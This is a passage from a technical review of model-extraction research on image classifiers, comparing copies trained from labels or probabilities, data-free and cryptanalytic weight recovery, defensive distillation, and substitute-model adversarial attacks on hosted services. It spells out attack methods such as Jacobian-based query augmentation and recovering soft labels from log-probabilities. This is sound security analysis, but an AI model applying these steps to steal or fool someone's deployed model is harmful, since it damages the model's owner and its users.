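The two losses change the copy's logits differently. For the loss on probabilities, the gradient with respect to the copy's logit for class i is p_i − q_i, where p_i is the copy's probability for that class and q_i is the victim's. For the loss on labels, the gradient is p_i − 1 for the class the victim named and p_i for every other class. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. In the earlier example, the victim gives the handwritten 7 probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and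 0.006, while a half-trained copy might give it 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Class | Victim | Copy | Gradient from probabilities | Gradient from the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.876 | 0.6 | −0.276 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.2 | 0.194 | 0.2 |

Training on the victim's probabilities lowers the copy's logit for 3 more than twice as fast as its logit for 1, and stops changing the copy once its probabilities match the victim's. Training on the label lowers both logits equally and keeps pushing the copy towards complete certainty.

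The relative probabilities of the wrong classes give the gaps between the victim's logits, such as the gap of 3 between the logits for the digits 1 and 3. The boundary between those two classes lies where the gap is zero. The probabilities for a picture of a 7 therefore help constrain where the victim separates 1s from 3s, which labels do only when the extractor happens to send images from both sides of that boundary. In a ten-class problem, a full set of probabilities contains nine independent numbers, while a label provides at most 3.3 bits.

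A copy doesn't need all the information in the probabilities to do well on ordinary images. Tramèr and colleagues found that their label-trained copies of models with several classes agreed with the victims more often on test data than on random inputs, and they inferred that test data mostly lie far from the victims' boundaries. A copy that puts a boundary in slightly the wrong place will still classify images far from that boundary correctly.

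### Accuracy from the same queries

Only about a quarter of the papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed tested both labels and probabilities. The attacks differ so much in query data, architectures and budgets that few of them can be compared fairly.

A survey by Wang and Luan (2026), *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, includes two comparisons. The first follows the test protocol of ModelGuard, a 2024 defence, and covers two attacks that choose their queries differently, both on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Knockoff Nets (2019) sends natural photographs from another collection, while JBDA-TR starts with a few images of the kind the classifier was trained on and repeatedly alters them to produce more queries. Wang and Luan ran the second comparison themselves, on a classifier trained on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of tissue samples. They queried it with everyday photographs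 and with images from a different medical collection.

| Victim | Queries | Copy's accuracy, probabilities | Copy's accuracy, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Other photographs (Knockoff Nets) | 87.32% | 83.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered images (JBDA-TR) | 75.50% | 62.55% |
| PathMNIST | Photographs and other medical images | 34.69% | 36.32% |

On CIFAR-10, extractors scored 3.8 points higher with probabilities than with labels when they queried the model with natural photographs, and 13 points higher when they used altered images. The difference suggests that probabilities partly make up for less useful queries. A better method of training the copy also makes up for having only labels. The most successful of the seven attacks tested with natural photographs reached 87.86% from probabilities and 86.16% from labels, a gap of 1.7 points. Switching to labels would therefore have given the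 model's owner very little protection against that attack.

On PathMNIST, by contrast, labels produced a more accurate copy than probabilities did. The margin is 1.6 points in Wang and Luan's table, which gives the figures above, and 3.1 points in their text, which gives 37.06% for probabilities and 40.15% for labels. The table is probably right, because its 36.32% appears again as the starting accuracy in their next experiment, which attacks the copy.

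That is weak evidence that labels are better, because it comes from a single pair of runs and both copies were poor compared with the victim, which classified 85.72% of test images correctly even though the researchers had deliberately poisoned its training data earlier in the experiment. Labels may have worked better because the victim had never seen anything like the query images. Its probabilities for a photograph of a bus, for example, may be close to arbitrary, so a copy trained to reproduce them in detail would learn mostly noise. The result is still a counterexample to the assumption that an extractor always does better with more output.

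The tables for these deep-network comparisons list accuracy but not fidelity or the number of queries, so they can't show whether probabilities help more with reproducing the victim's mistakes than with getting answers right. There is reason to expect that they do, since the wrong-class probabilities describe how the victim behaves on images that are hard for it to classify.

### Labels without natural images

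An extractor who has no suitable photographs can generate images instead. Early attacks trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, to produce images on which the victim and the copy disagreed as much as possible. This training requires the victim's gradients, which the extractor estimates by changing an image slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. The attack takes around 20 million queries in total. This method doesn't work with labels, because a slight change to an image almost never changes the label, so the estimated gradient is almost always zero.

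Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, got round this by using the copy's gradients in place of the victim's. Their attack has four stages:

1. Train a generator to imitate a set of unrelated images, so that its output at least looks like pictures.
2. Ask the victim to label generated images, and train a first copy on the labels.
3. Adjust the generator so that its images still resemble the unrelated set but spread more evenly over the victim's classes.
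4. Train a new copy, then update generator and copy in turn until the queries run out.

The third stage is the important one. An extractor who sees only labels learns nothing about a class that never appears among them. The generator's loss therefore includes the term Σ α_j log α_j, where α_j is the average probability that the copy gives to class j over a batch of images. The term is lowest when this average is the same for every class. The extractor can compute it from the copy's outputs alone, and the copy's estimate improves as training goes on.

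The attack used about 8 million queries against CIFAR-10 classifiers, compared with 4 billion for the previous label-only method. Wang and Luan list the copy's accuracy as 91.24% and the victim's as 95.59%, in a table headed "soft-label", although the attack uses only labels. According to Sanyal and colleagues, the copy's accuracy is comparable to that of earlier attacks that used probabilities, and a version of their own attack with access to probabilities beat those earlier attacks by around 3%.

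Oliynyk and colleagues call an attack data-free only if it uses no real data. Some of the "data-free" experiments don't meet that definition, because their unrelated images were photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. But the attack also worked with synthetic pictures of overlapping shapes on a plain background, and those experiments do meet it.

Image generators have since made the first stage much easier. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a commercial-style image generator prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name, trained a copy on the resulting images, and only then queried the victim for labels. With 5,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 victim that was 93.92% accurate, their copy reached 81.51% accuracy. The attack by Sanyal and colleagues reached 11.17% with the same number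 of queries, little better than guessing among ten classes.

The copy had most of that accuracy before it sent the victim a single query. Shi and colleagues report 80.6% at that point, so the 5,000 labels added about one point, and even 200,000 labels brought it only to 87.86%. The experiment mainly shows that someone who knows the class names can train a fair CIFAR-10 classifier without querying the victim. The victim contributed more on CIFAR-100, where the copy started at 45.5% and 150,000 labels raised it to 60.51%, compared with the victim's 79.89%. Fidelity would be the better measure here, since there is no particular reason for a model trained without the victim to make the same errors.

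### Exact weights from labels

A separate line of research uses methods from code-breaking to try to recover a network's actual weights. Most of this work concerns fully connected networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. The network is therefore linear within each region where the same neurons are active, and its decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where some neuron switches on or off.

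An extractor who sees only labels can begin the attack by halving intervals to find the boundary, as with logistic regression, and then following the boundary to a bend.

1. Collect a large number of bends, and measure the direction of the boundary on both sides of each.
2. Work out which bends belong to the same first-layer neuron. Together they determine its weights, except for the sign.
3. Find the sign, which decides on which side of the bend the neuron is active.
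4. Use the recovered layer to repeat the process for the next one.

Researchers in this field call an attack "soft-label" if the attacker sees the logits, though the term already has other meanings. They solved that case first. Carlini and colleagues started this line of work in 2020, and by 2026 others had recovered trained networks end to end from their logits.

Extracting a model from labels was much harder. An attack published in 2024 took exponentially many steps. Carlini and colleagues published a faster one in 2025, but when they tried it on trained networks, they used access to the networks' internals to find the signs. They later demonstrated the complete attack without such access on a network whose weights they had chosen rather than trained.

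*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) claims the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. Its advance is in the third step, recovering each neuron's sign. When a neuron is active, its weights contribute to the direction of the boundary, so the angle between the weights and the boundary varies more from bend to bend on the active side than on the inactive side. The extractor has already measured these directions, so it needs no new queries to compare them. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method found the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons, while the older method found 337 from the same bends. In that test, the researchers supplied all the other information without error.

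The networks that Ito and colleagues extracted in full were far smaller, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. They had trained these networks on MNIST digits or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

| Victim | Queries | Agreement with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
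| Fashion-MNIST, 6 hidden layers | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The copies contained every neuron except those that were never or hardly ever active. This is impressive cryptanalysis, but not yet a practical threat. The smaller networks have about 13,500 weights and constants, and the extractor needed about 390,000 queries for each weight or constant. At the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, extracting each smaller network would have cost about $530,000, and each larger one over $10 million, although anyone could train these networks on a laptop. The larger networks' two extra layers made extraction 20 times as expensive, mainly because the attack collected 400,000 bends instead of 20,000.

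The attack also requires unusual access to the service. The extractor must know the architecture, be able to submit any numbers as an "image", and receive answers computed with high precision. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 inputs of random noise, so the percentages in the table do not directly measure how often the copies agree with the original model on images of digits or clothes.

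### Why a copy trained on every probability still differs

Full probabilities do not guarantee high fidelity either. The answers constrain a copy only at the inputs the extractor sent. That is enough for logistic regression, where three answers determine a model with two features. Deep networks are so flexible that many different networks can fit all the answers and still disagree about the next image.

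Even when the answers contain enough information to copy the model, training may fail to use it. Tramèr and colleagues sent 2,225 queries to a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters and received five probabilities for each, so they had several times as many equations as unknowns. The copy still disagreed with the victim on 1.3% of test inputs. With five times as many queries, disagreement fell to 0.04%. They note that the loss for such a network can have local minima, points where training settles although a better solution exists.

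In ordinary distillation, the student has everything an extractor would want, including the teacher's full probabilities and often its training data. Yet Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that students frequently differed from their teachers by a surprising amount, even when the two had the same architecture and a perfect match was possible. They attributed this largely to the difficulty of the optimisation, and found that the choice of distillation data also mattered.

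They also found that matching the teacher more closely did not always make the student more accurate. So imperfect fidelity may not hurt an extractor who wants to sell a rival service.

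## Is a student trained on soft labels harder to extract?

The evidence so far suggests that a student trained on soft labels is probably not harder to extract. In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) extracted image classifiers with and without distillation and found no significant drop in the fidelity of the copies. But their students learned from ordinary teachers, so the result does not cover defensive distillation, which produces saturated outputs that can hide much of the information an extractor wants. That protection exists only if the service rounds its outputs, and any owner can get the same effect without distillation.

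### What each answer reveals

In the earlier three-class example, an ordinary network gives an image the logits (5, 3, 0), and a student trained at T = 20 gives it (100, 60, 0). *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) also describes this enlargement of the logits. An extractor who sends this image to both models may get much more information from one than from the other, depending on how the service reports its answers.

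| The service returns | Ordinary network | Student trained at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | first class | first class |
| Probabilities at T = 1, three decimals | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 |
| Log-probabilities at T = 1 | −0.13, −2.13, −5.13 | 0, −40, −100 |
| Probabilities at T = 20, three decimals | 0.373, 0.337, 0.290 | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 |

If the service rounds the student's probabilities, the extractor gets only a label, but if it returns log-probabilities, the extractor can recover the soft label the student learned from. For example, dividing log-probabilities of 0, −40 and −100 by the distillation temperature of 20 gives 0, −2 and −5, which the softmax turns into the soft label (0.876, 0.118, 0.006).

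The extractor doesn't need to know the training temperature. Papernot and colleagues suggest 20 for their MNIST network, and an extractor could try a few similar values, or choose the one at which the classifier's confidence about matches its accuracy. A wrong guess does little harm. If the extractor divides by 10 instead of 20, a copy can fit the resulting targets with logits twice the usual size, and doubling every logit doesn't move the decision boundaries.

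Even plain probabilities can reveal the gaps between logits if the service prints them in scientific notation. The student's second probability is about 4 × 10^-18, whose natural logarithm is −40. Although 32-bit arithmetic stores the top probability as exactly 1, it can represent numbers as small as about 10^-45. A student trained at T = 100 would have gaps of 200 and 500 in this example, which would make its lower probabilities too small for 32-bit arithmetic, but 64-bit arithmetic could still represent them.

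A service that rounds probabilities to a fixed number of decimals withholds information on some inputs but not all. At four decimals, the runner-up's probability shows up only if it is at least 0.00005, which means its logit is at most about 9.9 below the winner's. If a student's logits are 20 times the ordinary size, this happens only on inputs where an ordinary network would have a gap below 0.5 and so be close to undecided. With two classes, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to probabilities of about 62% and 38%.

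An extractor can find such inputs quickly for a simple model. One example is the logistic regression from the previous section, with its weights of 2 and −1 and b = 0.5 all multiplied by 20 to imitate saturation. The service rounds p to four decimals.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | p | log(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.0000 | none |
| (0, 1) | 0.0000 | none |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5000 | 0 |
| (0, 0.4) | 0.8808 | 2.00 |
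| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9820 | 4.00 |

The first two answers are no more informative than labels, but they show that the boundary lies between the two inputs. The extractor tries the midpoint, then takes small steps away from it. The last three answers give three equations, whose solution is w₁ = 40, w₂ = −20 and b = 10. Extraction took five queries, compared with three without saturation. The first midpoint happened to land on the boundary, and an extractor would usually need to halve the interval several more times.

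Deep networks have no such shortcut, and natural images seldom lie that close to a boundary. An extractor who sends photographs to a classifier with saturated, rounded outputs would mostly be working from labels. In the comparisons described earlier, working from labels lowered accuracy by 0 to 13 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues give some idea of how much a victim's confident answers reduce the fidelity of a copy, even without distillation. They extracted each victim once with images it had never seen and once with 70% of its own training images. The training images produced worse copies. Fidelity was 90.2% with training images and 93.2% with new ones on Fashion-MNIST, 82.6% and 92.7% on UTKFace (face photographs labelled by race), and 47.8% and 58.9% on STL10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle). They suggest that a victim answers more confidently on images it has trained on, so its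 probabilities contain less information. The extractor also had 30% fewer images when it used training images, which may account for part of the difference.

Saturated, rounded answers deprive legitimate users of confidence scores, just as returning only labels would. The owner can restore the scores by running the student at its training temperature, but this also gives the extractor soft labels again, as the last row of the first table shows.

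### Do soft labels make a model a bad teacher?

Distillation could still protect a student in another way, if training on soft labels made the student's outputs less useful for training a copy. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) treats ordinary distillation as a special case of extraction, so research into which networks make good teachers is also relevant to which ones are easy to extract.

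Most of that research concerns label smoothing, which means training on the smoothed labels described earlier. A digit classifier that fits such labels perfectly gives every picture of a 7 the same probabilities, 0.9 for 7 and 0.011 for each other digit. An extractor learns no more from these soft outputs than from the label alone, because a 7 that resembles a 1 gets the same probabilities as one that doesn't.

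Real networks don't fit their labels that well on new images, and researchers disagree about how much the effect matters. In 2019, Rafael Müller, Simon Kornblith and Geoffrey Hinton reported that label smoothing can make a network more accurate but a worse teacher, because it erases information about how an image resembles other classes. Shen and colleagues countered in 2021 that smoothed teachers can still train good students. In 2022, Chandrasegaran and colleagues replied that the result depends on the distillation temperature, and recommended a low one for smoothed teachers. If Chandrasegaran and colleagues are right, a smoothed victim has less protection than the 2019 result suggests, because an extractor can also choose the temperature.

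The argument is hard to apply to a distilled student, because a teacher's soft labels contain the similarities that smoothing erases. If the theory about bad teachers is correct, a student that has learned those similarities should be easier to learn from than a network trained on smoothed labels.

Training on smoothed labels can also make a model leak more about its training data. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) studied model inversion, an attack that reconstructs typical images of each class from a classifier. Label smoothing made models more vulnerable to this attack. Smoothing with a negative factor, which sets the target for the correct class above 1 and the others below 0, made them less vulnerable.

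Model inversion is a different attack from extraction, but Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) note in their review of earlier attacks in *Attackers Can Do Better* that it can give an extractor better query images. Label smoothing might therefore make a victim's probabilities less useful to an extractor but make images reconstructed from the victim more useful. Struppek and colleagues did not set out to measure extraction, so their results don't show which effect would be larger.

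### Accuracy, size and pretraining

Distillation usually changes a model's size substantially and its accuracy slightly, and either change could affect how well an outsider can copy the model. Two studies seem to disagree about the effect of accuracy.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SECURITYNET*, extracted 389 classifiers that others had published online. They used each victim's full probabilities on half of its training images to train a medium-sized network, ResNet-18, for 30 epochs (passes through the data). More accurate victims tended to produce less accurate copies, with correlations of −0.69 on CIFAR-10, −0.87 on CIFAR-100 and −0.84 on ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 classes. Most ImageNet victims above 75% accuracy yielded copies below 40%, and the copy of a very large victim, with about 146 million parameters, reached only 25.6%.

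Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber came to the opposite conclusion. They trained three CIFAR-10 victims: a small network called SimpleNet and two larger ResNet-34s, one of them pretrained on ImageNet. They then ran 180 variations of a label-only extraction attack on each. With 45,000 of the original CIFAR-10 training images as queries, the copies had the following fidelity.

| Copy | SimpleNet victim (91.76% accurate) | ResNet-34 victim (93.61%) | Pretrained ResNet-34 victim (97.14%) |
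|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 91.95% | 93.50% | 96.84% |

For the pretrained copies, fidelity rises with the victim's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues explain this by showing that a victim's mistakes are harder to copy than its correct answers. Copies with the same architecture as the victim reproduced 95% to 98% of its correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes, so a victim that makes fewer mistakes is easier to copy. They describe the victim's accuracy as a limit on fidelity, although one copy of SimpleNet slightly exceeded this limit, agreeing with SimpleNet on 91.95% of images.

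Fidelity is also a poor measure of what the owner could lose. The pretrained ResNet-34 copy of the middle victim classified 96.67% of test images correctly, three percentage points more than the victim, so a thief could use it to offer customers a more accurate model than the owner's.

The two studies probably disagree because their extractors differed in strength. In the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 copies averaged about 80% of their victims' accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, even SimpleNet copies, trained on 20,000 labels without pretraining, reached 88% to 93%. The 2023 extractor made more queries, about 25,000, and received full probabilities for each, so its weaker results suggest a problem with how it trained the copies. A larger copy did worse still, by an average of 29% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that larger copies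 don't help, but a large network trained for only 30 epochs may have needed more training.

The 2025 study also contains a milder version of the 2023 result. When Oliynyk and colleagues queried the victims with 45,000 computer-generated images, SimpleNet copies agreed with the two victims trained from scratch on 68% of test images, but agreed with the pretrained victim, which was the most accurate, on only 51%. An accurate victim may therefore be harder for a weak extractor to copy because its behaviour is more complex, but easier for a strong extractor because the victim makes fewer mistakes.

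Zhang and colleagues found the positive relationship too, in a cluster of poorly performing models published mainly by researchers who study adversarial examples. In that cluster, the correlation between the victim's accuracy and the copy's was 0.998. Such a high correlation was almost inevitable, because many of the copies agreed very closely with their victims and so had to have almost the same accuracy.

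Neither study gives much reason to expect defensive distillation to protect a model from extraction. It keeps the same architecture and lowered accuracy by at most 1.37 points in the original experiments. In the 2025 figures for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the copy matched 98.4% of the victim's correct answers and 21.1% of its mistakes. If those rates hold, each point of accuracy the victim loses lowers fidelity by about 0.8 points, so a loss of 1.37 points would lower it by about 1.1. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that a defence that lowers the owner's accuracy as much as the attacker's is no better than deploying a worse model. By this estimate, defensive distillation would lower the victim's accuracy by more than it lowered the copy's fidelity.

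The evidence is mixed on whether smaller models are easier to extract. The 2023 results suggest that replacing a very large model with a small student would make extraction easier. But Liu and colleagues extracted five architectures and saw no clear relation between a victim's complexity and the attack's success. Oliynyk and colleagues think the difficulty of the classification task matters more than the victim's size.

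Pretraining offers a slightly better argument for protection. Oliynyk and colleagues found that copies reproduced more of a victim's mistakes when both models had the same kind of training. The rate was 44% when both started from scratch and 51% when both were pretrained, but only 21% when a pretrained network copied one trained from scratch. A distilled student learned from a teacher the extractor has never seen, so some of its mistakes may also be hard to reproduce. Even so, for a victim that is 97% accurate, reproducing 21% of the mistakes instead of 51% lowers fidelity by less than one point.

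### Extracting models with and without distillation

Only a direct comparison can show whether these effects together provide any protection. The chest x-ray experiment by Imam and colleagues showed no protection, but it compared only the accuracy of the copies. Liu and colleagues measured fidelity, which they call agreement.

The teacher was VGG19, which has 16 convolutional layers, and the student was VGG11, which has eight. Both have three fully connected layers. The student learned from soft labels at T = 20 and the original hard labels, with a weight of 0.7 on the soft labels. Each victim returned a probability for every class. The extractor knew the victim's architecture and used those probabilities to train a copy with the same architecture for 50 epochs. These are the averages over ten runs on three of the four image collections.

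| Images | Queries | Fidelity, undistilled victim | Fidelity, distilled victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | New images | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Training images | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| STL10 | New images | 58.9% | 61.8% |
| STL10 | Training images | 47.8% | 51.0% |
| UTKFace | New images | 92.7% | 91.8% |
| UTKFace | Training images | 82.6% | 83.6% |

The distilled victim was easier to copy in five of the six comparisons. The differences on UTKFace are no larger than the variation between runs, so they are probably noise. The differences on STL10 are about three points, several times larger than that variation, and are evidence against the claim that distillation protects a model from extraction.

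The victims' accuracy only partly explains this. On Fashion-MNIST, the student was more accurate than its teacher (91.9% compared with 90.5%), so Oliynyk and colleagues would predict higher fidelity. On STL10, the two victims were almost equally accurate, at 58.8% and 58.7%, yet the student was clearly easier to copy.

Overfitting may explain the STL10 result. Liu and colleagues found that victims that had memorised their training images were harder to extract, presumably because an attacker without those images can't reproduce what the victim memorised. Such victims are more exposed to membership inference, an attack that determines whether an image was in the training data. Across the study's undefended models, the success of the two attacks had a correlation of −0.82. Distillation reduced the accuracy of one membership inference attack on STL10 from 68.2% to 61.6%, which suggests that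 the student had memorised less. Papernot and colleagues had expected soft labels to reduce overfitting and considered this an advantage, but it may make the student easier to extract.

The experiment is a seriously weak test of soft labels because the student was also much smaller than the teacher. Liu and colleagues did not report extracting a VGG11 trained on hard labels alone, so soft labels may have given some protection that the smaller network cancelled out. The copies also differed in architecture, because each used the same one as its victim.

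The soft labels may also have had less influence than their weight of 0.7 suggests. At high temperatures, the gradient of the soft-label loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T², so people who combine this loss with a hard-label loss normally multiply it by T² to compensate. Liu and colleagues don't mention this factor in their description of the method. If they left it out, the hard labels would have dominated training at T = 20, and the two victims would have differed mainly in size.

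Still, the test fits the usual reason for distilling a classifier, which is to replace a large model with a small student. A company that does this and returns full probabilities should not expect the student to be harder to extract.

A test that isolates the effect of soft labels would need victim models with the same architecture and training images, including some trained by defensive distillation at several temperatures. The same extractor would attack each victim three times, once each with labels, rounded probabilities and log-probabilities. If saturation is the only source of protection, students trained at high temperatures should be harder to copy than the other victims from rounded probabilities, but about as easy to copy from labels or log-probabilities.

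### Distillation with a penalty for being copied

The owner can also change what the student learns, so that copying it becomes harder. *MISLEADER* does this by training the student against a simulated thief. The owner begins with a finished model, the teacher, and repeats these steps:

1. Alter the training images with random crops, flips, distortions and colour changes, to stand in for an extractor's queries.
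2. Train a simulated copy to match the student's probabilities on the altered images.
3. Measure how far the student is from the teacher and the correct labels on the unaltered images.
4. Update the student to reduce that distance while increasing its distance from the simulated copy.

The student's loss in the last step is

L_distil(teacher, student) − λ · L_copy(copy, student)

L_distil combines a hard-label loss with a soft-label loss multiplied by T². L_copy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence on the altered images, and λ sets how much accuracy the owner risks for protection. The owner trains several students with different architectures this way, deploys them together and returns the average of their probabilities.

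Distillation has a modest role in *MISLEADER*, which describes the distillation loss as the part that keeps the deployed model useful to ordinary customers. The second term and the mixture of architectures are meant to make extraction harder. The paper reports that the method makes copies less accurate, both when extractors query with real images and when they generate their own. But none of its ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time) takes out the second term or tests plain distillation alone, so the results can't show that distillation contributed to the protection. They also cover only the copies' accuracy, not their fidelity.

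The penalty also serves the stated goal only indirectly, because the goal is to prevent a copy from resembling the original teacher, while the loss penalises its resemblance to the deployed student. A copy could differ from the student's exact probabilities and still choose the same classes as the teacher, in which case the extraction would have succeeded.

The case for mixing architectures rests on earlier findings that attackers extract a model less successfully when their network's architecture differs from the victim's. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, however, the best copy of SimpleNet was a pretrained ResNet-34, which agreed with the victim more often than a copy with SimpleNet's own architecture did.

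*MISLEADER* gives a theorem for extractors who query with real images, under the simplifying assumption that these images come from the same distribution as the owner's training data. The theorem bounds the gap between the loss measured on a finite sample and its true value, but it doesn't guarantee that a copy will be poor. With λ set to zero and a single student deployed, the method becomes plain distillation, so extracting that student would show how much of the protection, if any, comes from soft labels.

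## Can a copy of a distilled student be used to fool the student?

Yes, an attacker who sees only a distilled student's labels can train a rough copy of it, make adversarial examples on the copy and send them to the student, which then misclassifies many of them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) reports that this attack worked on students distilled at all three temperatures tested. Other attacks work without a copy, by querying the student many times with slightly different versions of one image.

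### Training the copy

The paper calls the copy a substitute. The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, architecture or training data, and gets one label per query. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect a small seed set of suitable inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Ask the victim to label the inputs.
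4. Train the copy on the labels.
5. Make one new input from every input in the set, add the new inputs to the set, and go back to step 3.

If the victim gives input x the label y, the new input is

x + λ · sgn(∂F_y/∂x)

Here F_y is the copy's output for class y, so ∂F_y/∂x is one row of the copy's Jacobian. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The step follows a direction in which the copy's output changes quickly. Papernot and colleagues reason that the copy needs more labels in that direction to learn where the victim's boundaries lie. They also tried random noise as queries, but the copies failed to learn from it.

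Each round doubles the set, so n seed inputs become n · 2^ρ after ρ rounds. An attacker who starts with 100 images needs 6,400 queries for six rounds and 102,400 for ten. The attacker can slow this growth by extending only κ randomly chosen inputs per round after the first σ rounds. The total is then n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries, or 3,600 for ten rounds with σ = 3 and κ = 400.

### How good the copy has to be

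The main test used MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on customers' data and returned only labels. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and MetaMind trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy without revealing its design. They then attacked it using two seed sets: 150 MNIST test images and 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The accuracies below are for the copies, and the query counts follow from the doubling rule.

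| Round | Queries, MNIST seeds | Copy's accuracy | Queries, hand-drawn seeds | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

An accuracy of 81.20% is very poor for MNIST. Even so, when Papernot and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method on this copy to alter 10,000 test images, MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of them wrong. It got 78.72% wrong when the images were altered using the copy that started from hand-drawn digits. Both rates include the about 5% of digits that the classifier would have misread anyway. The alterations were large (ε = 0.3), though a person could still read the digits.

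Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google were just as easy to fool. Logistic regression copies, built with 800 queries each, produced examples that fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the researchers did not use them.

Fooling a model therefore takes far fewer queries than copying it faithfully. The label-only attack described earlier needed 108,200 queries to copy a network of 20 hidden neurons, while Papernot and colleagues used 2,000 labels to train copies with more than 100,000 parameters. An inaccurate copy can be enough partly because the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If two networks have the same signs for an image, the method alters the image identically for both, even if the networks differ in other ways. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs for copies and an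 undistilled victim over the MNIST test images, and a chi-square test rejected the hypothesis that they were independent. The signs agreed most in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and copies that agreed less with the victim produced adversarial examples that transferred less often.

The copy's accuracy still matters more than the paper suggests. Papernot and colleagues conclude that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated, because in a test on traffic signs a copy with 60.12% accuracy did at least as well as two with 71.42%. But across the nine copies of a single MNIST network that they also report, the correlation is about 0.88. Much of it comes from three copies without convolutional layers, which transferred worst, and one with the victim's own architecture, which transferred best. The other five were 75% to 79% accurate and fooled the victim 61% to 66% of the time,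 with no clear relation between the two. Even the least accurate copy, at 68.99%, produced examples that fooled the victim 47% of the time. A defence that lowers a copy's accuracy by ten points may hurt a thief who wants to sell a rival service, but it gives little protection against adversarial examples made with the copy.

### The test on distilled students

MetaMind, Amazon and Google did not offer defensive distillation, so Papernot and colleagues trained their own MNIST students at T = 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to each student, with full access to its weights. But when they applied it to a copy trained on the student's labels, the resulting adversarial examples fooled the student at every temperature. The paper plots the success rates for different values of ε but doesn't give them in the text.

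Papernot and colleagues suggest that distillation shrinks the student's gradients near its training points, while the undistilled copy still has the gradients that the attack needs. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* corrects one detail, arguing that the gradients vanish at every input the student classifies correctly, not just those near training points. This fits the saturation explanation better.

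The two-feature student from the previous section, with weights of 40 and −20 and b = 10, shows how an attacker can use a copy to get around saturation. Suppose the attacker has used the student's labels to train an imperfect copy with weights of 1.8 and −1.1 and b = 0.4. The attacker wants to alter the input (0.5, 0), which both models put in class A.

| At the input (0.5, 0) | Student | Copy |
|---|---|---|
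| w·x + b | 30 | 1.3 |
| p, in 32-bit arithmetic | 1 | 0.786 |
| Computed slope of p with x₁ | 0 | 0.303 |
| Computed slope of p with x₂ | 0 | −0.185 |
| ε needed to change the label | above 0.50 | above 0.45 |

The attacker can't tell from the student's slopes how to change the input, but the copy's slopes show that lowering x₁ and raising x₂ will lower p, which is also true of the student. Changing each value by 0.47 in these directions fools the copy but not the student, while a change of 0.55 fools both models. Attackers who use a copy therefore move the input some way past the copy's boundary, which is one reason attacks through a copy need larger changes than direct attacks.

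An undistilled model with weights of 2 and −1 and b = 0.5 would label every input the same way as this student, so the attacker would have ended up with the same copy. Saturation can't affect an attack that uses only labels, so distillation could hinder the attack only by moving the student's boundaries, which it barely does.

A copy also gives the attacker its logits, which Carlini and Wagner's attacks need. *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018) concedes that an attacker who can't see a distilled network's logits can still fool the network by running the high-confidence version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on a copy.

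### How far the result reaches

The test on distilled students covers only handwritten digits and a single attack method, and Papernot and colleagues report neither the accuracy nor the fidelity of these copies. The experiment therefore shows that the students were easy enough to copy for this attack, but not whether distillation made them slightly harder or easier to copy than other models.

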